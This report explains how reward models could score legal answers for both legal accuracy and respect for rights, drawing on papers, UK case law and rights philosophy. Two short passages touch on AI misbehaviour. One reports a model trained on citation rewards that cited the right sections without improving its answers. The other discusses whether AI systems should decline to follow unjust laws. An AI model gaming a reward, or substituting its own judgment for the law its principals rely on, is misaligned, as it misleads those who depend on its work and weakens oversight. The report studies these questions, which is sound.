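# Combining legal accuracy and rights-based criteria in a single reward model for preference training

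## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to score law and rights with one?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that takes a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers build reward models to train a second language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is one form of preference training, the training of a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better.

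For legal questions, a "better" answer can mean at least two things. Legal accuracy is how correctly an answer states and applies the law in force, including in its citations and conclusion. A rights criterion tests whether an answer respects the rights in a national constitution or a human rights text. An answer can do well on legal accuracy and badly on a rights criterion, or the reverse.

### A protest tomorrow

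A town ordinance requires a permit for any gathering of more than ten people. A user asks a chatbot whether a protest can go ahead tomorrow. In this example, whose facts and laws are invented, the ordinance is in force, and the national constitution protects a right of assembly but does not invalidate permit rules like this one.

Answer A quotes the ordinance correctly but omits the right of assembly, so someone who read only A wouldn't learn that a right was at stake. Answer B gets the law wrong by stating that the right of assembly makes the ordinance void. Answer C mentions both a permit and a right to protest, but only vaguely. Answer D is full of rights language and contains a fabricated citation.

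A good lawyer wouldn't write any of the four answers. Preference training can still use them because it only requires a judgment of which answer in a pair is better.

### From pairs of answers to a score

In the classic set-up an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks one. The usual way to get from many such choices to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a question x has a score R(x, y), and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that an annotator will prefer the first answer, y⁺, to the second, y⁻:

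P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding a hundred points to every answer to the same question would not change them. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that question.

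Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer minimises −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), averaged over all the pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose. The penalty on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. In the second case, training moves the scores to correct the order.

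This procedure does not refer to law. Suppose most annotators prefer answer B because it is what a would-be protester hopes to hear. The reward model will then learn to score B above A, even though the ordinance is still in force. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for human rights: preference-based training follows aggregated human judgement, whereas human rights law contains norms that bind regardless of what people prefer. The scores therefore depend heavily on who compares the answers and what instructions they follow.

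### Using the score, and doing without it

Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning can raise the policy's scores. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for training legal AI against formally verified law, describes how it works. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so the advantages are roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Older methods such as PPO train an extra network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses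 the group's average.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every reward equals the group mean and the policy learns nothing about which answer to prefer. A reward, including any composite score that combines several criteria into a single number, therefore has to separate the answers that the policy actually produces.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. The trick is algebraic. Reinforcement learning from preferences normally charges the policy for drifting away from a reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this stage, with a coefficient β that sets the price. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best possible policy under such a charge in closed form. For a single reward R it is:

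π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the Z term, which is the same for both answers, cancels:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

Every quantity on the right is a probability that the policy or the reference policy assigns to an answer, so the developer can adjust the policy directly until it fits the annotators' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback as two mathematically connected uses of the same labels. DPO also works at scale. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred language models trained this way on more than 200,000 preference pairs. However, DPO produces no separate scorer to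 inspect, and the labels must already reflect both law and rights if both are to count.

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests both routes on legal text. It trains the same eight-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal tasks and measures it on five of them, including predicting the applicable statute and the length of a criminal sentence. DPO raised the average score from 57.78 to 58.13, and GRPO with a learned reward model raised it from 60.62 to 66.66. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the GRPO run began from a model that had already trained on worked examples. The result shows that a learned reward can improve a policy's legal answers, but it provides no evidence about rights, which the reward did not cover.

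### Rubrics and judge models

A verdict that A is better than D doesn't show whether the annotator objected to the fabricated citation or just disliked the tone. A rubric lists the reasons in advance as separately scored criteria, often with weights. Scale AI, a data company that trained a small model to write legal case analyses, used rubrics of 7 to 20 items in four categories: essential, important, optional, and "pitfall" for common mistakes. A rubric for the protest question might have separate items for the threshold of ten people, whether the cited authorities exist, and the right of assembly.

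Training can produce far more answers than lawyers have time to read, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores answers against the rubric or compares them. Cai and colleagues had one rate each answer from 0 to 1 on its treatment of the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision, without seeing a reference answer, and averaged the ratings. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a question and an answer and asked for a verdict on whether the answer was in line with the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, along with a severity rating from 1 to 9. Judge models have therefore already been used to score legal accuracy and rights separately.

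Judge models add computing time to training. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), training took 41.6 hours when a judge model scored the reasoning against a rubric and 18.6 hours when the reward depended only on whether the model got the court's final order right.

A developer can use rubric scores directly as the reward, or use them to label pairs of answers and then fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the labels. Cai and colleagues labeled pairs because their rubrics often gave identical scores to answers of different quality. The "preferences" in their data therefore largely reflect how a judge model applied criteria that legal experts helped write. No lawyer chose between the two answers in each pair. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the reward model will also miss whatever the judge model misses.

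### Two meanings of "constitution"

The word "constitution" is likely to confuse readers who come to this subject from law. A national constitution is the supreme law of a state, but in AI development a constitution is often a document of principles that a company writes to guide its model's training. In *Reflect* (2026), for example, "constitutional" alignment covers value-laden principles in natural language generally, and the example given is a principle against biased language. This report calls a company's document of this kind a developer's constitution.

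The two are easy to confuse because they overlap in content. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) listed principles for the company's Claude models, eight of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In one phase of training, a model compared two responses using a single principle from the list, and its choices replaced human feedback. One principle was to choose the response that most respected a group of freedoms, including freedom of assembly.

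A judge model applying only that principle to the protest would plausibly pick answer B over answer A because B puts the right of assembly first, even though B gets the law wrong. Another principle on the list favours responses that do not give the impression of specific legal advice, which might favour C for its vagueness. The list mentions "inaccurate" content only in passing and has no principle on stating the law correctly. Training on a developer's constitution can therefore include a rights criterion of a sort while barely addressing legal accuracy.

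In January 2026, Anthropic moved further from legal texts by replacing the list with a long explanatory document, which it wrote was not intended to be "a rigid legal document". Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that the original version included principles from the Universal Declaration and the revised one does not. Their larger objection is that a company's alignment document lacks the authority of law, which legislatures and courts make through public processes that people can contest. A reward meant to measure respect for constitutional rights has to be based on the national constitution and how courts interpret it.

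### Two criteria, one number

Everything described so far produces one number for each answer or one winner for each pair. This is awkward for answers A and B, because A is more legally accurate but B probably does better on a rights criterion. B at least takes the right of assembly into account, although one could object that wrong advice about a valid ordinance doesn't serve a protester's rights. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent that A is better on the law and B is better on rights.

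An annotator who picks the better answer decides how to weigh legal accuracy against rights without recording that decision. Worse, if half the annotators care mostly about the law and choose A, and the other half care mostly about rights and choose B, the reward model fits a probability of 50% and gives both answers the same score. It would do the same for two answers that nobody could tell apart, so the scores don't show that the annotators disagreed about values.

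Li and colleagues criticize standard reinforcement learning from human feedback for having a single objective, when people's preferences involve several attributes that can conflict. They give each attribute its own Bradley-Terry reward, then combine the rewards using weights or minimum levels. This keeps conflicts between attributes visible until the rewards are combined. Someone still has to choose the weights and minimums, and for law and rights that choice is as much legal and political as technical.

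No published system appears to combine a reward for legal accuracy with a reward for respect for rights. Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, on 4 December 2026, found none. This is weak evidence of absence, because the searches did not cover news and a company could be doing this without publishing it. For now, claims about how a combined reward would behave are inferences from work on one criterion or the other, or from training on several objectives in general.

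Many systems have already been trained for legal accuracy. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) adds up weighted rewards for the right answer, the right format and legal validity. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a reward for citing real statutes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models to score answers against retrieved legal texts, using criminal law from Victoria, Australia, and reports that their accuracy remains well below the level at which human experts agree. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, test legal reward models at five levels (knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing), but have no level for respect for rights.

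Most work on rights tests models. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 1,152 scenarios in eight languages to see when the models would accept limits on rights. Raad and colleagues tested four models on 1,124 questions. They recommend that developers add rights-based examples to their training data, but they did not try this in their own study.

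Two projects come closer to filling the gap. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) checks a legal text classifier for equal treatment, using Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights as the standard, but the classifier sorts documents and doesn't score answers. *C3AI* (2025) trained language models on rights-based principles, using 58 principles from Anthropic's list in one version and 15 in another. This trains a model to prefer answers that sound respectful of the right of assembly, but hardly trains it to check whether the ordinance applies.

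## When does a legally accurate answer conflict with a person's rights?

A legally accurate answer often doesn't conflict with a person's rights, because if a right is part of the law in force, an accurate answer has to take it into account. The two can conflict when a valid law violates a right, or when the right comes from a text or moral view that courts don't apply. A developer who wants to reward both accuracy and respect for rights needs to know which of these situations a question falls into, because a rights score serves a different purpose in each.

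### When the right is part of the law

The Human Rights Act 1998 gives people in the UK most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Legal Action Group's *Human Rights Act 1998 ss3, 6–8 and Sch 1* reprints the key sections. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with Convention rights. Section 3 requires courts to read statutes compatibly with those rights as far as possible, so an adviser who reads only the plain words of a statute can get the law wrong.

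Some rights can override a statute. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) describes the case of Lydia Lorenzo, a dual British-Spanish national who worked at the Spanish embassy in London and alleged unfair dismissal, racial discrimination and harassment. Spain argued that the State Immunity Act 1978 barred her claims because she was a Spanish national. The Court of Appeal upheld a tribunal's decision to set aside the bar for claims within the scope of EU law. For any other claims, the court could only declare under the Human Rights Act that the bar breached the right to a fair trial, which left the bar in force.

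An answer telling Lorenzo that the Act barred all her claims would have cited a real provision but still been wrong. A legal accuracy rubric should penalise that error. If a separate rights criterion penalises it again, the answer loses marks twice for one mistake, but it would lose them only once for a wrong filing deadline, which could also end her case. A developer may well want to penalise errors about rights more heavily, but it's better to do that openly, with a larger weight, than by accidentally counting them twice.

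### When a valid law breaches the right

Fiona Mercer, a support worker for a care provider, helped plan a lawful strike and took part in it. Her employer suspended her on normal pay, so she lost overtime pay. She relied on section 146 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which protects workers from detriment (punishment or other disadvantage) for union activities "at an appropriate time". That excludes working hours unless the employer consents, and strikes normally take place in working hours.

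In *Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Mercer* (2024), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that section 146 did not protect strikers. It also held that this breached Article 11 of the Convention, on freedom of assembly and association, because UK law gave strikers no protection at all against sanctions short of dismissal. The court therefore made a declaration of incompatibility under section 4 of the Human Rights Act, a formal finding that a statute breaches a Convention right. Such a declaration does not affect the statute's validity, operation or enforcement, so the law Mercer had challenged stayed in force.

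The lower courts had disagreed about whether section 146 could be read to protect strikers. The Employment Appeal Tribunal thought it could, which would have made the right part of the statute's meaning. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading and refused to make a declaration. The Supreme Court also rejected the reading, because it would have required judges to make policy choices that belonged to Parliament. Nearly five years passed between Mercer's claim and the final ruling.

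Suppose a striker had asked a chatbot in May 2024 whether the 1992 Act protected her from suspension. An accurate answer would have been that it did not, and that the Supreme Court had just held this lack of protection to be a breach of her rights. That answer should score well on both legal accuracy and rights. Telling her that her right to strike protected her would have been more comforting, but could have cost her money. The two criteria would conflict here only if the rights criterion penalised the accurate answer for its unwelcome conclusion.

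Suppose her employer had asked for a letter suspending everyone who joined the strike. The letter might have been legally sound, but it would have helped the employer suspend workers in a way that the UK Supreme Court said nullified the right to strike. Here the two criteria do conflict, because the model would be helping the employer use the law against the workers' right.

Conflicts of this kind often end when the law changes. The Ministry of Justice counts 63 declarations of incompatibility between October 2000 and July 2025. Later legislation or other measures dealt with 28 of them, 5 concerned provisions that Parliament had already amended, and higher courts overturned 13. The other 17 were unresolved, including one from May 2021. Neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to act on a declaration.

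Parliament responded to *Mercer* with the Employment Rights Act 2025, which creates a right not to suffer detriment for taking protected industrial action. UK Labour Law Blog (2026) calls the reform long overdue. The right depends on further regulations. According to Mondaq's *UK Industrial Action Reform*, the draft regulations cover every kind of detriment, though a proportionate deduction from pay for time on strike doesn't count as one. Paris Smith's *Industrial Action* (2026), a law firm's note, gave 30 October 2026 as the planned starting date. An answer that lawyers correctly marked as accurate in 2024 becomes wrong once those regulations take effect, so a reward model trained on the old label would favour outdated law.

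### When courts cannot enforce the right

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, not a treaty. The US Supreme Court considered its legal force in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). The US Drug Enforcement Administration had hired men to abduct Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, and bring him to the United States for trial. He sued one of the men, arguing that the abduction was an arbitrary arrest, which both the Declaration and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibit.

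The Court held that the Declaration does not impose legal obligations by itself. The Covenant, a 1966 treaty, binds the United States internationally, but the United States ratified it on the understanding that it would not create obligations enforceable in federal courts. Alvarez-Machain lost, and an accurate answer about his prospects would have been discouraging even though his arrest clearly went against the Declaration.

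A rights criterion based on the Declaration therefore adds a standard that legal accuracy doesn't contain. How much it adds depends on the country, so a developer can't use one classification of a right everywhere. In the UK, for example, someone whom the police detain arbitrarily can rely on the right to liberty in court, because the Human Rights Act covers it.

Rights can also come from morality alone. Some people believe everyone has a right to cross borders in search of work, though neither UK law nor the Universal Declaration grants one. A developer who scores answers by whether they respect such a right is taking a side in a moral dispute and should say so.

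### Why a rights verdict takes legal reasoning

Unlike politeness, respect for rights is hard for a judge model to assess from the answer alone. Most rights have limits, and an answer that accepts a limit may be respecting the right as the law defines it.

Lawyers distinguish absolute rights from qualified ones. Nothing can justify infringing an absolute right. The standard example is the right not to be tortured, under Article 3 of the European Convention. The state may restrict a qualified right under certain conditions. For example, Article 11 allows restrictions on assembly if the law provides for them and they are necessary in a democratic society for aims such as public safety.

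Article 29(2) of the Universal Declaration allows the law to limit people's rights only to secure respect for the rights of others and to meet the "just requirements" of morality, public order and general welfare in a democratic society. An answer that accepts a permit rule for protests can therefore be consistent with the Declaration.

Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend, or "derogate" from, some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It may not derogate at all from certain rights, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Not all of these rights are absolute, since even in normal times Article 18 lets states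 limit how people manifest their religion, though not what they believe.

To decide whether a limit on a qualified right is justified, courts in many countries use a proportionality test. Lord Reed set out the UK version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about a Treasury order that cut an Iranian bank off from the UK financial sector. The court asks four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
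2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
4. Do the measure's benefits outweigh its effects on people's rights?

Suppose the validity of the town's permit rule for gatherings of more than ten people were still an open question. Keeping traffic safe is an important aim, and a permit system gives the police advance warning. It's less clear why protesters should need permission rather than just notify the police, or why the threshold should be ten people rather than fifty. The final balance depends on how often the town refuses permits and how long it takes to decide. A reward model given only the user's question and the chatbot's answer has none of this information.

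Judges can agree on the test for proportionality and still disagree about the result. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed and Lord Sumption described the test in much the same way, but Lord Sumption found the order disproportionate and Lord Reed dissented. In *Mercer*, the UK Supreme Court noted that the right to strike is neither absolute nor a core right under Article 11, and that states have some latitude in protecting it. The court said Parliament might have struck a fair balance if it had enacted some protection against sanctions short of dismissal. The sentence "your employer may discipline you for striking" could therefore describe a breach of rights under one country's laws and a lawful compromise under another's.

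The Ministry of Justice also describes the case of Jesse Quaye, who committed a murder as a child and was sentenced at 18. A 2022 Act barred people sentenced at 18 or over from seeking a later review of their minimum term. In February 2024 the High Court declared this incompatible with the right to liberty and the ban on discrimination. Thirteen months later the Court of Appeal found it compatible with both and set the declaration aside. Labelling the provision a breach of human rights would have matched the latest ruling in 2024 but contradicted it in 2025. Quaye's was one of the 13 declarations overturned on appeal, about a fifth of the total.

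The scores for legal accuracy and rights are therefore unlikely to be independent. A judge model that reasons badly about law will probably make mistakes on both, so a high score on one is weaker evidence for the other than it seems.

### Balancing rights or giving them priority

A developer who scores answers on both legal accuracy and respect for rights has to decide whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about the related question of whether enough benefit to society can justify infringing someone's right.

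Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, defends balancing in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He treats rights as principles, which people should realise as far as the law and the facts allow. The more a measure interferes with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. In later work he rates the interference and the importance of satisfying the competing principle as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), then divides the first by the second. Compulsory health warnings on cigarettes interfere lightly with a tobacco company's freedom, and the health reasons for them are serious, so the result is 1/4. A result below 1 means the interference is justified. The full formula also includes the general weight of each principle and the reliability of the evidence.

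A weighted sum fits Alexy's view best, provided the rights score falls steeply for serious infringements. On his scale, the step from moderate to serious counts twice as much as the step from light to moderate. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that balancing takes away the strict priority rights are supposed to have, and that no rational standard exists for the weighing. Alexy replied that people can make these judgements rationally, citing the tobacco case as an example. His reply is persuasive for cigarette warnings, but *Bank Mellat* shows how little agreement there can be in harder cases.

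The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "political trumps" in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). If someone has a right, making society somewhat better off is not enough to justify denying it. Dworkin accepted that a government might override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. This supports a high threshold, so that extreme stakes could justify an infringement but ordinary gains in accuracy or helpfulness could not. A weighted sum has no such threshold, because a large enough ordinary gain can always outweigh an infringement.

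In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, meaning limits on how anyone may pursue a goal. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would permit one violation to prevent several others. In a reward model, a gate works like a side constraint because it gives no reward to an answer that infringes a right, however good the answer is otherwise. A training rule that only keeps the average number of infringements low is closer to the view Nozick rejected, because many harmless answers can offset one harmful one. Nozick left open whether a constraint might give way to avoid a moral catastrophe.

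In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave equal basic liberties lexical priority over economic and social gains. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A reward model that followed this rule would compare two answers on rights first and on accuracy only if they tied on rights.

Rawls also noted that if people can never fully satisfy the first principle, the second never applies. A rights score from 0 to 100 would have this problem, because two answers would rarely get the same score and accuracy would hardly ever count. A pass mark for rights would solve it, because accuracy would then decide between the answers that pass.

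These philosophers wrote about what governments and individuals may do to people, not about legal answers. Their theories apply most directly to requests for help, such as the employer's request for suspension letters. Misstating the law doesn't usually give anyone more freedom, so it's hard to see how any of the four views would justify giving a striker a less accurate answer about her legal position.

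### Should the law be a training target at all?

Kolt and colleagues want developers to design AI systems that follow legal rules much as a person in the same position would have to, even where those rules don't formally apply to AI. Their argument counters one possible objection to rewarding legal accuracy, which is that law is a poor guide to what AI systems should do.

Kolt and colleagues base their argument partly on democratic legitimacy and partly on the kind of guidance that law provides. Courts test legal rules in real disputes and give reasons for their decisions, so the law builds up detail that short company documents lack. It also has methods for resolving conflicts between values, such as proportionality. Anthropic's 2023 list of principles contained conflicting values with little guidance on choosing between them, though Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic tried to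 fix this in the 2026 version. Legislatures and courts also keep changing the law, so the training target stays current, although developers still have to update their training data and tests.

This supports legal accuracy only indirectly, because the argument is mainly about what AI systems do. A model could explain insider trading law perfectly and then trade on inside information. Kolt and colleagues similarly say that most tests measure how well systems perform legal tasks, while few measure whether systems comply with the law. Understanding the law is necessary for following it, but a reward for accurate answers doesn't train a model to follow it.

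The law is also often unsettled. They reply that any rules written in ordinary language are ambiguous, including the ones companies write for their models, and that law at least has precedent and established methods of interpretation. This is a good defence of law against the alternatives, but an annotator still has to decide what to do with Quaye's case while an appeal is pending. The sensible approach is probably to reward an answer for reporting the uncertainty.

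Laws also differ between jurisdictions, and a system could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. Kolt and colleagues suggest combining location data and instructions about jurisdiction with regularly updated legal databases, and testing whether systems identify the right jurisdiction. The choice is often easier for legal questions, because the facts of the dispute usually indicate which country's law applies. If the user leaves those facts out, the system has to ask for them or state its assumptions to answer accurately.

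The most serious objection is that laws can be unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also accept that strict obedience can be wrong in ordinary cases, such as when a driver needs to break the speed limit in a medical emergency. They describe law as a "lower bound", meaning that following it is necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. This works when the law requires too little, but less well when it requires something wrong, since a system that refuses to comply has gone below the supposed minimum.

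They are less certain about laws that are not openly immoral but deepen existing inequalities, such as a tax that mainly harms a politically powerless minority. A system that chose which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. As one response, they consider aligning systems with universal human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them. This adds a separate rights criterion as a check on the law. It limits the system's discretion but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide which limits on those rights are justified, and there may be no court with the power to settle this.

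## How can legal accuracy be turned into a score?

A simple program can check whether an answer's citations match a list, but deciding whether the cited laws apply to the facts requires judgement closer to a lawyer's. Developers have built rewards of both kinds. Exact checks take few resources to run and their results leave little to dispute, but they cover only a small part of what makes an answer right.

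### Checking citations and final answers

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, trained three models of about seven billion parameters each to answer questions about Thai law. Each prompt contained a question and up to ten sections of legislation from a search tool. The model had to put its reasoning, answer and citations in separate labelled fields. The citation reward had three parts:

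- 1 point if the output follows this format
- 0.5 points if every section it cites was in the prompt
- up to 1 point for how closely its citations match the sections the question depends on

An output that fails the format check scores zero, because a program can't reliably find its citations without the expected format. An output that passes but cites a section from outside the prompt gets only the first point.

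An F1 score measures how closely the citations match. It combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct sections that the model cites). Suppose a question depends on four sections, and the model cites two of them plus an irrelevant one from the prompt. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2, so F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2), or about 0.57. The total reward is about 2.07 out of 2.5.

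On commercial law questions like those in the training data, GRPO raised the citation F1 of one model, Typhoon2, from 0.36 to 0.68, while ordinary supervised training on the same data raised it to 0.57. The GRPO run also rewarded answers for resembling a reference answer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues rewarded another of the models for citations alone, its citation F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference answer than before training and contradicted it slightly more often. A model can evidently learn to cite the right sections without getting better at explaining them. Adding the resemblance reward raised citation F1 further, to 0.70, and improved the answers too.

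The method did much worse on complex tax rulings. The trained models' citation F1 was between 0.16 and 0.25, and one of the three cited less accurately than before training. Part of the cause was the search tool, whose own F1 on these questions was only 0.48. The resemblance score also had almost no relationship to the quality of the answers on these rulings. One likely reason is that opposite answers, such as "you need a permit" and "you don't need a permit", can be nearly the same text.

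As an alternative, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had a large judge model score the answers for coverage and contradictions. Training with these scores gave somewhat better results on some of the tax measures, but took 264 GPU-hours instead of 104. Adding the judge's scores to the resemblance score gave worse answers than using either one alone. They suspect that the rewards needed rescaling, which they didn't have the resources to try. Adding a rights score to an accuracy score is likely to cause similar trouble.

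*Unilaw-R1* concentrates on the final answer. Its training questions are multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, so a program can compare the model's choice with an answer key. The reward is:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. Legal validity is scored 0, 1 or 2, depending on how closely a judge model rates the reasoning as agreeing with the standard solution. The weighted total is at most 1.2. A right choice can still earn 1.0 when its reasoning scores 0, while a wrong choice earns at most 0.3 even when its reasoning scores 2. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on three legal benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%. A chart shows faster learning and higher accuracy with the legal validity term than without it, so even a small weight on reasoning may help.

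Scoring against an answer key rewards lucky guesses as much as knowledge, which matters most when there are only two possible answers. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict whether the Supreme Court of India had accepted or rejected an appeal and to explain why. A trained classifier judged the prediction, and the reward was 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, with no reward for the explanation.

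The resulting system did worse than supervised models and GPT-3.5. Nigam and colleagues blame the reward model, the complexity of legal language and the lack of legal pretraining. They used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so their result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. But it does show that checking answers against a court outcome isn't enough to make a reward useful.

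### Turning legal rules into code

An answer key covers only the questions someone has already answered. If a legal rule were a computer program, a developer could work out the right answer for any set of facts. *Closing the Loop* builds on this idea with a design borrowed from mathematics, where systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof use a language model to propose proof steps and a separate program to accept or reject them. In the legal version, the language model translates legislation and precedent into a formal language, and a verifier checks the result. The verifier's decision is also used as the reward.

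The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for legislation. Catala represents a rule as a condition, a consequence and a list of exceptions. Take the town ordinance again, and suppose it has two exceptions: funerals never need a permit, and events in the main square always do. The program would then handle different gatherings as follows:

- A march of thirty people triggers neither exception and meets the condition of more than ten people, so it needs a permit.
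- A funeral of thirty people in the cemetery triggers one exception, so it doesn't need a permit.
- A funeral of thirty people in the main square triggers both exceptions, so the program returns a conflict error, a sign that the ordinance is ambiguous.
- A picnic for eight in a park triggers no exception and doesn't meet the condition, so the program returns an "empty" result. This signals a gap in the rules.

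*Closing the Loop* promises provable correctness for questions like these, and for deadlines and tax calculations. But the proof only shows that the answer follows from the code, so the code has to match the law. In an experiment the article cites, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. Valid syntax is a low bar, because a translation that changed "ten people" to "a hundred people" would also meet it and would consistently reward wrong answers. Comparing several independent translations could catch many such errors.

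A harder problem is that many legal terms have unclear limits. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished a rule's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra of doubt", using the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers cars but may not cover toy cars. In the same way, thirty marchers are clearly a gathering, but thirty people queuing outside a bakery may not be.

For questions in the penumbra, *Closing the Loop* offers a weaker guarantee: that an argument covers every required step and that the steps connect logically. A verifier could check whether an answer on the permit rule addressed all four questions of the proportionality test, but not whether ten people is a reasonable threshold. *Closing the Loop* suggests that the penumbra will shrink as courts decide more cases. It may, but courts also reverse themselves, as in Jesse Quaye's case, and someone would have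 to update the code each time.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric can cover questions that have no answer key and no formal code. Cai and colleagues worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into three dimensions, called Style, Element and Chain.

Style measures how closely an answer's wording resembles real Chinese court judgments. A program compares five features: legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases. For each feature k it computes a distance dₖ from a reference set of judgments and divides it by sₖ, the average distance for another set of real judgments. The score is the negative of the average:

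Style = −(1/5) × Σ dₖ/sₖ

For example, sentences in the reference judgments have a mean length of 64.7 characters and a standard deviation of 45.3. If an answer's figures are 40 and 30, its distance from the reference is √(24.7² + 15.3²), or about 29. Real judgments have an average distance of about 26, so this answer is slightly less typical than the average real judgment.

The Style rubric ranked the real judicial text above a model's imitation in 79% of pairs. But it doesn't test whether the law is stated correctly, so an answer could invent a statute and still score well. Sounding like a judge also may not help someone asking about a protest. A developer who wants to reward accuracy for ordinary users should probably leave Style out.

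Element covers the substance of an answer: the parties, facts, statutes and decision. The judge model is instructed to give very little credit for a reference to "relevant law", much more for naming a law and article number, and the most for also stating what the rule says. It deducts more marks the further a sum of money is from the correct figure. Since the judge has no reference answer, it must rely on its own knowledge of the law to catch a wrong article number.

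Cai and colleagues tested the rubric by using it to pick the best of five models' answers. The models averaged 49.6 on the Element tests, and the answers the rubric picked averaged 60.3. Picking by the statutes criterion alone gave 60.0, while picking by the parties criterion alone gave 49.6, no better than the average. The rubric weights its four ratings equally, which obscures the fact that the statutes rating accounted for nearly all of the improvement on these tasks.

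Chain scores the reasoning on whether its steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. If a task prescribes the steps, a program can do much of this checking. Otherwise, a judge model looks for defects such as a conclusion that comes before its reasons. "Correct" mostly means supported by the material provided, so an answer could reason perfectly from a repealed statute and still get a good Chain score.

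### From rubric scores to a learned reward

Because their rubrics often produced ties, Cai and colleagues used them to label pairs of answers for training reward models. They had five language models each answer every question, then scored the answers with the rubric for one dimension. They discarded questions where all five scores were the same. From the rest, they formed three types of pairs: the best answer with the next best, a high-scoring answer with a middling one, and a middling answer with a much worse one. This trains the reward model on both subtle and obvious differences.

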